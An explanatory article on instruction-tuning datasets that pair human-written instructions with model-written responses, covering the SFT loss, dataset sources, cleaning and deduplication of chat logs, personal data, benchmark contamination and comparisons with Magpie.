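# Alignment training data that pairs human-written instructions with model-generated responses

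## What these datasets are and what a model learns from them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that gives a probability to every possible next token, given the text before it. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Developers first train the model to predict the next token over a huge body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions, because the most likely continuation of a request may be another request. For example, it might follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*).

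Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Each example pairs an instruction (a user's question, request or task, which many papers call a prompt) with the assistant's response. This training is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT; "instruction tuning" usually means the same thing. Writing good responses is slow and expensive for people, but chatbot users produce instructions for free. Many developers therefore take the instructions from people and have an existing model write the responses, which makes a hybrid dataset. The model that writes the responses is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student.

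A later stage of training often uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one instruction, with the better one marked. Training pushes the student towards the marked response and away from the other. The mark can come from a person or from a judge model, a language model that developers use to score, compare or filter responses. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) used about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection.

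Judge models also do much of the grading once a student is finished. Three tests come up again and again in this literature, and two of them depend on a judge:

- MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn conversations, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and measures how often the judge prefers the student's answer to a reference model's. The first version compares against text-davinci-003, an old OpenAI model, and the second against GPT-4, as Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, so a score on one says little about a score on the other.
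- IFEval needs no judge, because its instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

### What the loss counts

During SFT the student writes nothing of its own. The training program feeds it an instruction and a finished response and, at each position in the response, reads off the probability the student gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is a number that falls as those probabilities rise, and training adjusts the student's parameters to lower it. For a dataset of k pairs, Hewitt and colleagues write it as

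L = (1/k) Σ −log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

where p is the probability under the student and the bar means "given". A response is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the instruction and on the response tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per response token. (Chatterjee and colleagues divide by the total number of response tokens instead of the number of pairs, which rescales the sum and leaves its terms alone.)

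Suppose a user types "Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the heating." That is 12 tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. The teacher answers with an email of 200 tokens. The loss for this pair is a sum of 200 terms, one for each token the teacher chose and none for the instruction. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the student gave it 0.01. Training therefore pushes the student most where it would have written something else. If the student starts out giving each token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 277, and if training raises that probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 139.

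The 12 human tokens add nothing to either total because they appear only to the right of the bar, as the condition. Predicting the teacher's most common greeting therefore improves the student's score a good deal, while predicting a human token such as "landlord" has no effect on it.

The instruction still matters because the teacher wrote this email in response to it, and the student learns to produce such an email when it gets similar requests. The person who wrote the instruction chose the task, but the teacher determined the email's length, its warmth and whether it included a warning about tenancy law. Long responses also have more weight than short ones, because a 400-token response adds twice as many terms to the summed training loss as a 200-token one.

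### Counting the instruction too, or leaving it out

Developers can also train the model on the instruction. Shi and colleagues tried a variant that adds a term for every instruction token except the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. The landlord example would then have 212 terms, of which 12 (under 6%) come from human-written text. Instructions in real chat logs are longer. In *WildChat*, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the average user turn is 296 tokens and the average reply is 441 (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), so about 40% of the terms would come from people.

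With this loss the student also learns to predict what users write. An assistant has no direct use for that skill, but Shi and colleagues found that the loss can reduce overfitting, where a model memorises training responses and does worse on new cases. The gains were largest on datasets with long instructions and short responses, or with few examples. On one set of 13,533 examples, the win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval rose from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a hand-picked set of 1,030 examples, it was almost unchanged (33.1% against 32.9%). Most hybrid datasets have hundreds of thousands of examples and responses longer than their instructions, so these results give little reason to expect large gains on them.

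Chatterjee and colleagues gave instruction and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and tested 35 combinations of weights on each of 15 pairings of base model and dataset, training 525 models in all. The usual setting, zero for the instruction and one for the response, never had the best average score, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the best setting by its scores on the same benchmarks, and the usual setting was one of the 35, so the best could hardly have scored lower. More than half of the gains were below 3%. The usual setting remains the standard choice, and everything said above about the landlord email applies to it.

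Hewitt and colleagues replaced each instruction in LIMA with an empty string and trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, on the responses. When a judge compared the result with the same model trained on full pairs, the response-only version won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model without this training won 2.4%. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, got similar results with four other base models. When they also mixed in refusals that state a safety rule, again without the requests, the models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on pairs. On a test that breaks each request into its separate requirements, though, a response-only model met 69% of them, while its counterpart trained on pairs met 77%.

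It would be easy to conclude that the responses teach everything. Two further results stand in the way.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B only on poems, paired with requests for them, and it won 22.9% of comparisons on general instructions. The base model with three hand-written rules and no fine-tuning won 24.4%. Training on chess games gave 2.1%, no better than the base model. Much of the ability to follow instructions evidently comes from the original training on ordinary text. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B ranked the right response to an instruction above a response to some other instruction 80.4% of the time. The narrowly trained models kept to the style of their training data only on instructions that resembled it. If the same holds for hybrid data, the range of human instructions determines how widely the model adopts the teacher's style.

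Chatterjee and colleagues also tested a response weight of zero, so that the student learned only to predict instructions. With a large and varied dataset, the student still improved on the base model in every test except AlpacaEval. Human-written instructions can evidently teach a student something by themselves, though the ordinary loss does not train it to predict them.

### Who wrote which half

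Instructions and responses play very different roles in training, so it helps to sort datasets by who or what wrote each. The table follows the one in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025), and its last column gives the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Instructions | Responses | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
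| Dolly | people | people | 15,011 |
| OpenAssistant 2 | people | people | 128,575 |
| OpenOrca | people | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 4,233,923 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | people | 25 models | 1,000,000 |
| WildChat | people | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 529,428 |
| Ma and colleagues' larger-teacher English set | people | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 453,055 |
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 52,002 |
| Magpie-Pro-Filtered | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 300,000 |

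Datasets written entirely by humans need many contributors. The software company Databricks recruited 5,000 of its employees to help write Dolly, as Willison recounts in *Free Dolly*. The first OpenAssistant release drew on more than 13,500 volunteers, who produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, according to Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. By contrast, the method in *Magpie* (2024) needs no human text at the point of generation. It gives a finished assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn. Because the model has seen that marker before many requests, it writes a plausible request and then answers it.

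The table leaves out datasets that pair model-written instructions with human-written responses. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023) and *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) describe how to build them. Developers first train a model on a small set of ordinary pairs to predict the instruction from the response. They then take passages from web pages and have this model write an instruction that each passage would answer. A second model, trained to predict responses from instructions, scores each pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that score 5 go into the dataset. This reverses the roles in a hybrid dataset, so every term in the SFT loss comes from the web text, and the model-written instruction is only the condition.

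The boundaries between the table's categories are not always clear. Ma and colleagues also built Japanese versions of their data and list those instructions as human, although DeepL, a machine translation service, produced the Japanese wording. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025), which documents training data for Polish language models, uses "hybrid" in a wider sense than human instruction plus model response, applying it to mixtures within a single text, such as a model's draft that a person then corrects. The counts also depend on the release. Zhao and colleagues report 1,039,785 conversations in WildChat, about twice the figure in the table.

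### From paid writers to chat logs

In 2022, people still wrote the responses. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers to about 13,000 instructions, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For another 33,000 instructions, the contractors ranked model-written responses. Preference data thus included model-written text from early on.

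By the end of that year, models had largely replaced people as the writers. For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) wrote 175 example tasks by hand and used them to prompt GPT-3, a base model, for more. Each prompt for new instructions contained eight examples, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3. The process yielded 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked cases. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the response was acceptable in only 58%.

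In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford started from the same 175 tasks but replaced GPT-3 with a better teacher, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. They report in *Alpaca* (2023) that generating 52,000 pairs cost less than $500. They trained a small Meta model, LLaMA 7B, on the pairs, and in a blind comparison by five of the authors, it won 90 times and the teacher won 89. It also learned to give short answers, as the teacher did. Generating whole datasets this way has since become more common, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this makes the origin of the data harder to trace.

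Human instructions came back into use with chat logs, which record conversations between real users and a working assistant. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations, collected between April and August 2023 on a free website where visitors could talk to 25 different models. WildChat's transcripts come from users who agreed to their publication in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. That collection has kept growing, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses a release, WildChat-4.8M, that runs to July 2025.

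A log of this kind is already a hybrid dataset, but its responses come from the models in use at the time of the conversations. Nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, which was soon out of date. Zheng and colleagues suggested keeping the users' prompts and having other models answer them. Ma and colleagues later did this. They discarded every logged response, kept each user's first message, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and had newer models answer the remaining 453,889 instructions.

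## Collecting and cleaning human-written instructions

Developers get human instructions from four main sources: older language tasks reworded as requests, paid writers, domain experts, and chat logs. The source largely determines the mix of situations in which the student model learns from the teacher model's responses, and cleaning then changes that mix, sometimes drastically.

### Four sources and what they cost

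The cheapest source of human-written instructions is existing datasets, reworded. Before chatbots, researchers had built many datasets for single tasks, such as summarising an article or judging whether a review is favourable. To turn a summarisation dataset into instructions, a person writes a template ("Summarise the following article") and a program inserts each article. According to NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*, the Flan 2021 collection covers 62 datasets with ten templates each, and a collection called P3 covers 177 tasks with about 11 each. A few thousand human-written sentences can yield millions of instructions. These instructions suit tasks with a definite answer but include little of the advice, drafting and open-ended conversation that people want from an assistant. OpenOrca, the largest dataset in the table above, takes its "human" instructions from Flan.

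Developers can pay people to write the kinds of instructions they need. Databricks asked its employees for seven kinds of task, including brainstorming, classification and questions about Wikipedia passages. But the writers have to imagine needs they don't have, and Ma and colleagues object that such data only simulates real use. Paying writers is also expensive. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowd workers $1 for a summary of about 100 words, which they put at $15 an hour. At $1 each, the 453,889 instructions that Ma and colleagues took from a chat log would have cost more than $450,000.

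Outlier, a platform that hires people to write prompts and rate model outputs, pays what is customary where the worker lives, so pay varies a lot by country. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts that has resulted from these differences. A developer who pays for European writers may therefore get writers from elsewhere.

Domain experts write instructions that casual users seldom type. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large model with public weights, describes tasks that outside vendors wrote around long source documents, each with a human-written marking scheme. Other vendors supplied tasks from manufacturing, finance, insurance and law. Expert-written tasks probably cost the most per item, and they are a poor guide to what the general public asks.

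Chat logs provide many realistic instructions, and the developer pays for computing instead of wages. Zheng and colleagues report that running the LMSYS website for five months took several thousand hours on A100 processors. The WildChat team ran short of budget and had to suspend its GPT-4 service from July to October 2023. But logs contain requests that developers wouldn't pay people to write, including vague requests, requests that switch language halfway, and a great deal of erotica. The figures below come from Zhao and colleagues, who ran OpenAI's moderation tool over each collection (for LMSYS-Chat-1M, over a sample of 1,000 examples).

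| Collection | Who wrote the instructions | Tokens per user turn | Turns in English | User turns flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | company employees | 110 | all | 0.00% |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 33 | 56% | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | visitors to a model-comparison site | 70 | 78% | 3.08% |
| WildChat | users of a free chatbot | 296 | 53% | 6.05% |

Real users are not necessarily typical users, though. Visitors to the LMSYS site came largely to compare models, and most of their questions concerned coding and software. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compares WildChat with logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing made up 21.6% of WildChat conversations and 3.5% of Copilot ones, while questions about homes and cars made up 1.2% and 4.9%, respectively. These differences make it hard to treat WildChat as a sample of the public, although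 they don't show the true mix of requests, because Copilot is attached to a search engine and its logs are skewed too.

### How WildChat obtained consent

Zhao and colleagues put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations, and did not require an account. Visitors first saw an agreement stating that the operators might collect messages, replies and technical details of the device, use them for research and product development, share or publish them, and keep them for as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked visitors to agree again, specifically to publication, and the chat window opened only after both steps. LMSYS relied on visitors accepting its terms of use.

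Asking users to confirm their consent twice is better than relying on one clause in a set of terms, but it covers only the users themselves. They also paste in emails and messages from colleagues, partners and clients, who have not consented. The arrangement also attracts some people more than others. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free, anonymous service may have drawn users on lower incomes, users in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and users who wanted to push the model towards prohibited content. Zhao and colleagues add that people shared the link on Reddit, so some communities there may be over-represented.

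### From a million conversations to 453,889 instructions

Ma and colleagues describe each step they took to clean LMSYS-Chat-1M, a useful example because every step is simple but has a drawback.

| Step | Remaining | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000,000 | |
| Remove conversations flagged as toxic | 732,392 | 267,608 |
| Keep the first user message, remove duplicates | 453,889 | 278,503 |
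| Remove over-long responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 453,055 | 834 |
| Remove over-long responses from Gemma-2-27B-IT | 453,671 | 218 |

The last two rows are alternatives, since each teacher answered the same 453,889 instructions.

The first step removed 267,608 conversations, more than toxicity filtering can explain. Zheng and colleagues report only 54,427 flagged conversations in the whole collection, about a fifth of that number. An unstated language filter would account for the rest. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) counts 777,453 conversations tagged as English. Removing 45,061 flagged conversations from these would leave 732,392, the number that remained after the first step. Those 45,061 would be 83% of all flagged conversations, close to the English share of the collection. Ma and colleagues also describe their instructions as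 English. The language filter is an inference from the totals, but it seems much more likely than a toxicity filter that removed a quarter of the data.

Ma and colleagues dropped toxic conversations because they wanted to improve how accurately a model carries out requests, and they left safety for later work. But a teacher would show how to refuse in its responses to harmful requests, so a student trained on the remaining data sees few refusals and gets little guidance on when to refuse or how to word a refusal. Ma and colleagues accept this and say that models trained on their data need further safety training. Reflection AI added such cases back from a separate source: direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) and harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. These make up 1.62% of the examples in the SFT data for the model meant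 to have the company's values.

The filter also removes some harmless instructions and misses some harmful ones. LMSYS counts a conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's tool flags any message in it, so a harmless opening question is removed if the conversation later becomes abusive. Zheng and colleagues also found many potentially harmful conversations that the tool had missed. On WildChat, Zhao and colleagues compared the tool with a second classifier, Detoxify. At least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%, and a manual check found that most of the turns flagged by just one were toxic. OpenAI's tool alone would have left in place about 42% of the turns flagged by either classifier. Of the WildChat user turns it did flag, 88.51% were sexual. Its other reported categories are harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, so it could miss a politely worded request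 for help with fraud.

Discarding the old responses means keeping only the first user message, because a later message such as "make it shorter" refers to a reply that no longer exists and may not fit the new teacher's reply. This rule discards nearly half of the 1,498,473 user turns in the English part of the collection, including the corrections and clarifications through which people explain what they meant. Reflection AI instead produced long conversations by taking human-written opening prompts from WildChat and having a model play the user from then on, for up to 32 turns.

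If 500 people type the same greeting, it counts 500 times in the loss, and the developer pays for 500 responses from the teacher model. Some of the repetition probably comes from the LMSYS site, which let visitors send one message to two models side by side.

The final step removes any response longer than 2,000 tokens, on the assumption that the teacher model had started repeating itself. This check takes little compute and affects under 0.2% of the data, but it would also discard a response that was long for good reason.

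### Templates and near-duplicates

Exact matching catches only identical messages, so it misses a script that sends the same page of directions thousands of times with a different product name at the end. Public chat logs contain many such messages. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats a conversation as templated if its first 500 characters appear in at least 100 conversations. By that definition, 774 templates make up 39% of WildChat-4.8M. The most common, found in 200,698 conversations, is a prompt for the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Another, found in 44,020, begins with a statement that the model is generating synthetic data. Most of this traffic arrived after September 2024, when people were evidently using the free chatbot as a back end for their own software.

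To find such cases, developers compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) uses runs of five on WildChat's opening prompts. If A and B are the sets of runs in two prompts, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

that is, the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. The threshold for a duplicate is 0.7. Comparing every pair in a million prompts would take too long, so a method called MinHash gives each prompt a short numerical signature (250 numbers here) and estimates J from how many of those numbers agree.

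"Write a polite email asking my landlord to fix the heating" has eleven words, so it contains seven runs of five consecutive words. Changing "heating" to "boiler" alters only the last run. The two prompts then share six of eight distinct runs, a similarity of 0.75, and the method removes one of them. Changing "landlord" to "neighbour" alters five runs, which lowers the similarity to 2/12, or 0.17, and the method keeps both prompts. In a 300-word template, changing one word alters at most five of the 296 runs, so the method detects the near-duplicate wherever the changed word appears.

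*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) takes a more manual approach: count all runs of seven in the opening prompts, then read the most frequent ones. One template turned up in 81,196 WildChat conversations, and 384,336 conversations were left after the near-duplicates had gone. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applies a similar filter to the larger release, with these results:

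| Step on WildChat-4.8M | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| After toxic conversations are out | 3,199,860 |
| Remove exact duplicates | 2,869,082 |
| Remove overlap with the earlier release | 2,110,103 |
| Keep English only | 1,016,665 |
| Remove repeated runs of seven | 247,830 |

Under 8% remains after filtering, and about three-quarters of the English conversations fail the last test. The total number of conversations in a log is therefore a poor guide to how many different instructions it contains.

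Removing repeats also affects whose requests are represented. Some repeated prompts come from one person's script, but others come from many people who want the same thing, and a filter that keeps a single copy treats a common need like a rare one. Reflection AI compromised by keeping up to three identical prompts from each template cluster. Counting by person also changes which tasks appear most common. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that story writing was the most frequent task in a random sample of WildChat. A few heavy users had produced much of the fiction, and when the researchers took one conversation per internet address and removed prompts with the same opening, requests for explanations became the most frequent.

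The language filter in the table above halves the data. Developers usually choose such a filter to suit their product. Reflection AI, for example, removed examples with non-English text because it trained its model mainly for English. The filters depend on automatic language tags, which are less reliable when users mix languages in one message, as some WildChat users do.

### Test questions and personal data

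People who try out a chatbot often paste in questions from well-known tests. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MT-Bench and from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. If those questions reach the training data, a student model can score well on the tests because it was trained on their questions.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a set of openly documented models, describes a procedure for removing test questions from training data. It compares only the prompts, because developers often replace the responses. A token in a test question counts as matched if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also occurs in a training prompt. If a single training prompt matches more than half of a question's tokens, the two count as overlapping. A training dataset counts as contaminated when it overlaps with more than 2% of the questions in any test. This partial matching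 also catches maths problems that differ only in their numbers, but it would miss paraphrases and translations.

Ma and colleagues list no such check among their steps, although they evaluate their student models on MT-Bench. In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) gave low contamination as one reason for choosing WildChat over LMSYS. They also valued its variety and that it keeps potentially toxic requests.

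Personal data is harder to remove because there is no fixed list to compare against. WildChat used Presidio, a Microsoft tool, with a name recogniser and custom rules to strip names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses in ten languages. It also replaced IP addresses with hashes, codes that still let researchers tell when two conversations came from the same address. Mireshghallah and colleagues ran a different detector on a sample of 5,000 English conversations and found some personal data in over 70% of them. That figure overstates the harm, since it includes fictional characters, names of organisations and bits of code wrongly flagged as web addresses. But the sample also held real people's email addresses, access keys for online services and a real passport number. Nearly half of translation requests contained some personal data, presumably because people translate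 real letters.

Detectors of this kind flag names and numbers, so they miss a user's account of drug use, a divorce or a sexual preference. Almost 15% of the sampled conversations touched on a sensitive topic. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, WildChat's creators removed more personal data after researchers reported what the first pass had missed. Personal data also remains in companies' private logs. Smith (2025) reports in Fortune that contractors who review conversations with Meta's chatbot told Business Insider they saw users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

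Masking personal information in the instruction matters even though the ordinary loss ignores the instruction. A teacher asked to polish an email will repeat the names in it, and the student then trains on those names in the response. Ma and colleagues kept the masks in the LMSYS instructions and left the responses unedited, reasoning that the teacher adds no new information about real people. However, the teacher can still repeat any personal information that the masking missed.

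### How much of the text people wrote

Crowd workers are paid by the piece, so they have an incentive to use a language model to work faster. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated how many do. In June 2023 they asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise medical abstracts, and received 46 different summaries from 44 people. They had trained a classifier on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. It classified 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as synthetic, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. Keystroke records showed that five workers had typed everything without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five of their summaries as human.

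The sample is tiny (the interval around the lower figure alone runs from 20% to 45%), and summarising is unusually easy to hand to a chatbot. Later evidence also suggests that crowd workers use models, but it gives no firmer estimate of how often. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed model-written answers. This doesn't directly measure the share of text that models wrote. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific, another such marketplace, admitted using a model for open-ended questions, and nine of the 155 people who answered the paper's own survey said they had used AI to fill it in. Researchers mostly detect model-written answers by a suspicious style or a suspiciously quick response, and six of the 44 had left the suspect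 text in their data without any special treatment.

Recruiting experts does not guarantee good data. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by Inc magazine, reports that contributors flooded a programme run by the data company Scale AI with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was meant to supply experts to train Google's models. The spam included GPT-generated text, and many of the contributors still got paid.

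None of these figures is specific to instructions. The rate may be lower for short prompts, since a one-line question is hardly worth outsourcing, but it could well be as high for the long, elaborate prompts that developers pay most for.

Chat logs remove the financial motive, but "human-written" is still a loose description of them because users paste in text from elsewhere. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a search tool for chat logs, describes a journalist who gave the chatbot an existing article and asked for a new one that hid the borrowing. Many jailbreaks are exact copies of texts that circulate online. One called "Do Anything Now" occurs 2,337 times in WildChat, from 531 users. Other prompts come from scripts that fill in the templates described above. Some pasted passages must also come from chatbots, since people ask one model to shorten or correct what another wrote. Logs don't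 record where submitted text came from, so nobody can determine the model-written share from the data, but it has probably risen since 2023.

A person, or a person's program, submitted these instructions but did not necessarily write them. They may be enough to teach a student model what people want done, because somebody who pastes a chatbot's essay and asks for a shorter version has a real need, but they are weaker evidence of how people write.

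### Translated instructions

Large collections of human instructions are mostly in English, so Ma and colleagues used machine translation for their Japanese data. The same two teacher models then answered in Japanese, yielding 453,802 examples from Llama and 451,450 from Gemma. Translation is much cheaper than hiring Japanese writers, and native material is scarce. In WildChat, for example, fewer than 2% of users had Japanese IP addresses.

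People still chose the tasks, but they were English-speaking visitors to an American website, so questions about Japanese tax forms, school entrance exams or how to address a superior are likely to be rare in such a set, however good the translation. Ma and colleagues found that their student models were weak on questions about Japanese culture, but further pretraining on Japanese text helped, so the choice of instructions does not fully explain the weakness. Translation also makes some requests unusable. If a user asks for the grammar of an English sentence to be corrected and the translator renders the sentence into fluent Japanese, the request that reaches the teacher model no longer contains the mistake.

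## Whether human-written instructions work better than model-written ones

Human-written instructions include duplicates, personal data and abuse, most of which model-written instructions can avoid. Using the human ones is therefore worthwhile only if student models learn more from them. Ma and colleagues tested this directly for general assistants, comparing mainly against Magpie because it was then the strongest public collection.

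### How Magpie draws instructions out of a model

A chat model reads a conversation as a single string, with fixed markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns start. Normally the user's text sits between the two markers, and the model writes what follows the assistant's marker. *Magpie* describes a program that sends only the user's marker, so the model writes the request itself. When the model produces the token that ends a turn, the program stops it, places the request between the two markers as if a person had typed it, and has the same model answer. The program samples each token from the model's probabilities, so repeating the procedure gives a different request.

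This works even on models whose developers left instructions out of the loss. *Magpie* suggests that such models still partly memorise the instructions in their training data. Pretraining on web text, which contains many questions, probably helps too.

Magpie's instructions cost very little to generate. On four A100 processors, Llama-3-70B-Instruct took 3.5 hours to write a million instructions and 150 hours to answer them, at a total cost of about $1.10 per thousand pairs. A developer who takes instructions from a chat log also needs the 150 hours to generate responses, so Magpie saves cleaning and privacy work but very little computing.

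Over half of the requests from the 70B model seek information, and a safety classifier marked under 1% of the data as potentially harmful, so a student model is trained on few requests that it should refuse. Reasoning problems are also scarce. Llama-3-8B trained on 300,000 filtered examples solved 47.9% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then put a description of a specialised assistant before the empty turn to make the model write requests in that specialism. With 150,000 extra examples in maths, code and reasoning, the score rose to 63.1%.

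In Magpie's own tests, human-written instructions did worse than model-written ones. The same student won 25.1% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on Magpie's data and 14.6% when trained on 652,000 WildChat conversations. But WildChat's responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Magpie's from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, so the responses differed as well as the instructions. A more telling comparison, between two ways of getting instructions from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, suggests that model-written data varies widely in quality. A student won 7.2% after training on 100,000 Self-Instruct examples and 22.0% after training on 300,000 Magpie examples.

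### Four students and one benchmark

Ma and colleagues trained four base models on their cleaned LMSYS instructions, once with responses from Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and once with responses from Gemma-2-27B-IT. They trained the same four on the strongest Magpie set, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote both halves. Each student then answered the MT-Bench questions five times, with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. These are the average scores:

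| Student | Human instructions, Llama responses | Human instructions, Gemma responses | Strongest Magpie set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.82 | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.79 | 6.58 | 6.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.10 | 6.92 | 5.61 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.49 | 5.44 | 6.85 |

With Llama-generated responses, human-written instructions score higher for three of the four student models. The lead is 1.49 points for Qwen but 0.42 and 0.32 for the other two, so an average over the students would not be very informative.

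The lack of multi-turn data in the human set partly explains OLMo's result. MT-Bench conversations have two turns, but the human set contains only opening messages, while this Magpie set contains multi-turn conversations. OLMo trained on human instructions did better than its Magpie counterpart on the first turn (7.50 against 7.16) and much worse on the second (5.39 against 6.50). Ma and colleagues treat the first-turn lead as sufficient validation of their data. That is reasonable for judging the opening instructions, but people also ask follow-up questions. The lack of multi-turn data can't fully explain the result, because the other three students did better on the second turn with the human set.

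The datasets in the table differ in their teachers and sizes as well as in who wrote the instructions. To separate these effects, Ma and colleagues cut their sets down to the size of three Magpie sets and trained Llama-3.1-8B on each.

| Examples | Teacher for the human instructions | Teacher for Magpie | Human | Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |
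| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-70B | 6.54 | 6.40 |

Human-written instructions led by 0.59 with 49,052 examples and by 0.68 with 200,000, the only runs that used the same teacher model for both kinds of instructions. With 300,000 examples, the human-written instructions led by only 0.14, even though their responses came from a larger teacher.

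The matched runs are not perfectly matched, because Ma and colleagues shrank their sets by having a model score every response and keeping the best. The 49,052 examples with human-written instructions are therefore roughly the top ninth of the full set. This selection may have helped a little, since training on the best 200,000 examples with Gemma responses gave a score of 6.50, compared with 6.40 for all 453,671. The paper's reported spread, about 0.1 for most scores, comes from sampling five answers from one trained model, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary across repeated training runs.

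The experiments also allow a rough comparison between the effects of instructions and responses. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 after training on LMSYS instructions with the best of their original 2023 responses. Replacing those responses raised the score by 2.67 points, about four times the gain from replacing Magpie's instructions with human ones.

### Test questions in the training data

The most serious problem with these results is that the LMSYS instructions contain prompts from benchmarks. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) reported this a year later in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*. They found 26 of the 80 MT-Bench prompts (32.5%) word for word in the LMSYS instructions, and 51% when they included near-copies. Exact matches were 24% for AlpacaEval and 0.2% for WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chat logs.

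A student trained on the human set may therefore have trained on a third of the test, with answers from a very strong teacher. Both same-teacher comparisons use MT-Bench, so the overlap could account for some or all of the human set's lead.

Ichinose and colleagues also retested the datasets with other benchmarks and a newer student, Qwen3-8B. In these tests, Magpie scored slightly higher than the human set with Llama responses on WildBench (42.9 against 42.1) and length-corrected AlpacaEval (34.8 against 34.6), and much higher on uncorrected AlpacaEval. It scored lower only on MT-Bench (74.1 against 80.1 out of 100), as one would expect if leaked questions had inflated the MT-Bench result. The human set with Gemma responses beat Magpie on everything except uncorrected AlpacaEval.

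They then removed every instruction that closely resembled a test prompt and trained Llama-3.1-8B on 80,000 examples from each set. The comparison includes WebR, which has a model rewrite web text into pairs of instructions and responses (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*).

| Training set after removal | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | WildBench |
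|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions, Gemma responses | 37.5 | 30.1 | 33.8 |
| Magpie | 25.2 | 32.2 | 26.5 |
| WebR-Pro | 32.7 | 35.9 | 39.4 |

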